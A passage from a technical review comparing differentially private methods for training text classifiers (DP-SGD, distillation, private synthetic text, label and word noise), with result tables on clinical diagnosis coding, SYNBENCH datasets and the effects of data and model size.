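- Synthetic training uses DP-SGD on a larger model, with three billion parameters, that writes artificial notes. The classifier then learns from these notes.
- Distillation trains two of the larger models with DP-SGD, each with half the budget. One writes artificial notes and the other scores them for each code. The small classifier learns to reproduce the scores, which is post-processing.

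| Method | Micro-F1, ε = 2 | Micro-F1, ε = 4 | Micro-F1, ε = 6 | Macro-F1, ε = 2 | Macro-F1, ε = 4 | Macro-F1, ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.275 | 0.298 |
| Synthetic | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 | 0.207 | 0.216 | 0.213 |
| Distillation | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 | 0.232 | 0.280 | 0.303 |

Without privacy, micro-F1 was 0.521 and macro-F1 was 0.499. The distilled model at ε = 6 recovered 63% of the non-private micro-F1. That percentage is generous, because assigning all 50 codes to every note would already give a micro-F1 of about 0.165. The distilled model recovered about 46% of the non-private gain over that baseline, and direct training at ε = 2 recovered about 26%.

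Accuracy is a poor guide here because the non-private model got 9.9% of its yes-or-no decisions wrong, while a program that never assigned any code would get only 9% wrong. Together, the error rates and F1 scores show how the noise changed the number of codes assigned. The non-private model assigned about 6 codes to an average note, of which about 2.7 were right. The distilled model at ε = 6 also found about 2.7 right codes but assigned nearly 12, so a clerk checking its suggestions would have to reject about 9 per note instead of 3. At ε = 2, the distilled model assigned about 30 of the 50 codes to each note.

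The loss also varied between diagnoses. F1 for coronary atherosclerosis was 0.67 with distillation at ε = 6 and 0.78 without privacy. Scores for the private models generally fell as codes became rarer, and the test left out thousands of codes rarer than these 50. Leaving them out is part of the reason the micro- and macro-F1 scores are close.

Several details limit what the figures show:

- Each result comes from one training run, so the 2.6-point advantage of distillation over direct training at ε = 6 could be due to chance.
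- The private models used a simpler optimiser than the non-private one, and memory limited their batch size. Part of the gap may come from the training recipe.
- All the models read only the first 512 tokens of each note, about 17% of the average length.
- The notes came from 39,540 admissions, so some patients contributed more than one note, but the stated ε covers a single note.
- Dufour and Duncan chose the thresholds for assigning codes on 5,624 real validation notes, which the stated budget does not cover.

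Label noise would be a poor alternative for this task even if the notes were public. Each note has 50 yes-or-no labels, so a total privacy budget of 6 leaves 0.12 for each label, and randomised response would flip 47% of them. For a code that appears on 9% of notes, the 44,778 noisy labels would carry about as much information as 50 clean ones.

### Classifiers trained on private synthetic text

A hospital that wants to give other researchers text instead of a finished classifier can train a text generator with DP-SGD and publish what it generates. Anyone can then train any classifier on this text without using more of the privacy budget.

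*SYNBENCH* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine medical, financial and legal datasets. It compared four methods for generating synthetic text: DP-SGD on a language model, DP-SGD on a diffusion model, AUG-PE and EPSVec. The last two leave the generator's parameters unchanged. AUG-PE repeatedly prompts a model for texts and uses noisy statistics to keep those that resemble the private ones. EPSVec computes one noisy vector from the private texts and uses it to steer the generator. Sun and colleagues then trained BERT-type classifiers on the synthetic text and tested them on real text.

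The table shows micro-F1 for one classifier per dataset. Each entry in the last three columns is the best score among the four methods. "Commonest" is the score from always guessing the most common answer.

| Task | Classifier | Commonest | Real text | Synthetic, no noise | Synthetic, ε = 1 | Synthetic, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer research sentences | BERT-large | 9.1 | 71.7 | 48.2 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
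| Obesity and related illness in discharge notes | Clinical-BigBird | 53.2 | 87.4 | 75.5 | 63.5 | 65.6 |
| Drug side effects in online posts | BERT-base | 41.8 | 78.6 | 66.8 | 52.0 | 56.8 |
| Code groups in discharge notes | BiomedBERT | 52.5 | 76.3 | 70.7 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Financial news, DMSAFN | FinancialBERT | 41.1 | 92.0 | 81.4 | 60.1 | 71.2 |
| Financial news, LC37FND | FinancialBERT | 50.2 | 82.7 | 75.7 | 57.3 | 58.8 |
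| Financial tweets | FinancialBERT | 65.6 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 69.1 | 68.5 |
| Asylum cases | Legal-BERT | 51.4 | 65.6 | 58.3 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| EU laws | Legal-BERT | 36.1 | 89.9 | 71.4 | 52.0 | 57.3 |

Part of the loss comes from the synthetic text rather than the noise. On the cancer sentences, a classifier trained on synthetic text without privacy scored 23.5 points lower than one trained on real text. Adding noise lowered the score by about another 25 points. On the asylum cases, none of the private methods did significantly better than always guessing the most common answer.

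Raising the privacy budget from 1 to 4 usually helped little, and Sun and colleagues think the methods make poor use of larger budgets. The columns also make the results look better than they would be in practice, because no method was best everywhere. A hospital that ran all four methods on its messages and kept the best would use four privacy budgets. Micro-F1 also understates the damage, because common labels dominate it.

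Synthetic text does not always lower F1 so much. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, trained ModernBERT on text from differentially private language models for two tasks. In the first, recognising one of 44 causes of death from an interview with someone who knew the deceased, F1 was 0.87 with real interviews and 0.83 to 0.84 with synthetic ones at ε = 1. In the second, recognising one of 227 genres from a book summary, F1 was 0.36 with real summaries, 0.22 to 0.30 with synthetic ones generated without privacy, and 0.02 to 0.03 with synthetic ones at ε = 1.

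Çano and Habernal give two reasons for the difference. The cause of death appears by name in more than 95% of the interviews, so a classifier can succeed by finding a word such as "malaria", while the genre almost never appears in a book summary. There are also far more genres than causes of death, so the private models had fewer training examples of each. The 10,000 summaries averaged 44 per genre, and the 6,000 interviews averaged 136 per cause.

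The choice of measure also matters in the genre results. Accuracy fell by a factor of about 4 between synthetic text without privacy and synthetic text at ε = 1, while F1 fell by a factor of 7 to 15.

### Comparing the four kinds of noise

The table brings together results for each place to add noise. A percentage is accuracy.

| Noise in | Study and task | What the stated ε covers | Trust | ε | Without noise | With noise |
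|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Zhu and colleagues, AG News | One label | Local | 0.69 | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| Labels | Zhu and colleagues, IMDb | One label | Local | 1.39 | 94.0% | 92.1% |
| Words | Qu and colleagues, SST-2 | One token, per unit of distance | Local | 100 | 92.9% | 70.3% |
| Words | Meisenbacher and colleagues, SST-2 | One sentence, per place in a word list | Local | 8.31 | F1 about 96 | F1 91.2 |
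| Sentence vector | Du and colleagues, SST-2 | One text in one epoch, per unit of distance | Local | 10 | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Sentence vector | *DP-Forward*, SST-2 | One text | Local | 8 | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| Gradients | Dm and colleagues, SST-2 | One text with its label | Central | 1 | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| Gradients | Dufour and Duncan, 50 diagnosis codes | One note with its codes | Central | 6 | Micro-F1 0.521 | Micro-F1 0.304 |
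| Gradients of a text generator | Sun and colleagues, LC37FND | One text with its label | Central | 4 | Micro-F1 82.7 | Micro-F1 58.8 |
| Gradients of a text generator | Çano and Habernal, causes of death | One interview with its label | Central | 1 | F1 0.87 | F1 0.83 to 0.84 |

Scores can be compared within a row, but mostly not between rows. Even the five rows that use SST-2 have budgets that measure different things. The guarantees for words and for Du and colleagues' vectors weaken with distance, and no general formula converts one distance into another. Du and colleagues' ε = 10 also covers only one of three epochs, and the score for *DP-Forward* probably comes from half the required noise.

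The label rows use an ordinary ε, not scaled by distance, but they protect only the labels. Comparing 89.5% on AG News with 93.1% on SST-2 doesn't show whether label noise or gradient noise lowers accuracy less, because gradient noise also protects the text.

Even the ε values in the gradient rows may not be directly comparable. Dm and colleagues assume fixed-size batches, which goes with the replacement convention for neighbouring datasets. Dufour and Duncan use Opacus, which follows the add-or-remove convention, so their ε = 6 could be as much as 12 under the replacement convention, with a larger δ. The difference between tasks is far larger than the difference between conventions. Gradient noise lowered the score on a balanced yes-or-no task by 1.7 points at ε = 1, and lowered micro-F1 on the diagnosis codes by about 22 points at ε = 6.

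Ranking the four kinds of noise would require testing them all on the same imbalanced text, with privacy budgets defined for the same unit and an F1 score for each class. None of the studies in the table did this.

### Data size, pre-training and model size

Privacy protection is more necessary when the dataset is small, but it also lowers F1 more. Wunderlich and colleagues trained BERT without noise on a reduced number of product descriptions.

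| Training texts | Accuracy on the third level of categories | Success of the membership attack (50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 41,625 | 89.3% | 53.1% |
| 4,000 | 78.5% | 64.6% |
| 400 | 37.8% | 75.0% |

A model trained on few examples memorises more of each one. In DP-SGD, the same noise is also larger relative to the signal, because the signal comes from fewer people. Compared with the benchmarks, a small clinic would therefore have more to protect and less data to average out the noise.

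Pre-training on similar text can make up for some of this loss. In Sun and colleagues' tests on cancer sentences, BiomedBERT, which was pre-trained on medical papers, scored only 2.3 points above BERT-large when both were trained on real text. When both were trained on the diffusion model's private text at ε = 4, BiomedBERT scored 30.6 and BERT-large scored 16.9.

Public benchmarks may exaggerate the benefit, because the generator's pre-training data may include the "private" texts. Sun and colleagues checked this for the cancer sentences with OLMo-2, a language model whose training data is published, and found 58% of the sentences in that data. They then trained generators at ε = 4 on sets of 4,000 sentences, varying the share that came from OLMo-2's training data. Raising this share from none to all increased the classifiers' gain over random guessing by 1.3 to 3.4 points, on a scale where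 training on real text scores 100. A hospital should not expect even this small increase, because its messages are not on the web.

The evidence on generator size is mixed. Among versions of Llama with one, three and eight billion parameters, the largest gave the best classifiers for drug side effects at every privacy budget, but the smallest did so for asylum cases.

For classifiers trained directly with DP-SGD, a larger model usually helps. In the diagnosis code test, the three-billion-parameter classifier used in distillation had only half of each total privacy budget. Trained at ε = 2, it reached a micro-F1 of 0.282, against 0.258 for the one-billion-parameter model at the same ε. At ε = 3, it reached 0.321, better than the smaller model at ε = 6 and only 0.009 below the distilled model, which used the full budget of 6. Dufour and Duncan did not train the larger classifier with the whole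 budget. If the hospital needs only a classifier and can run the larger model, it could skip the text generator and spend all of ε = 6 on the classifier. The result would probably beat the distilled model.
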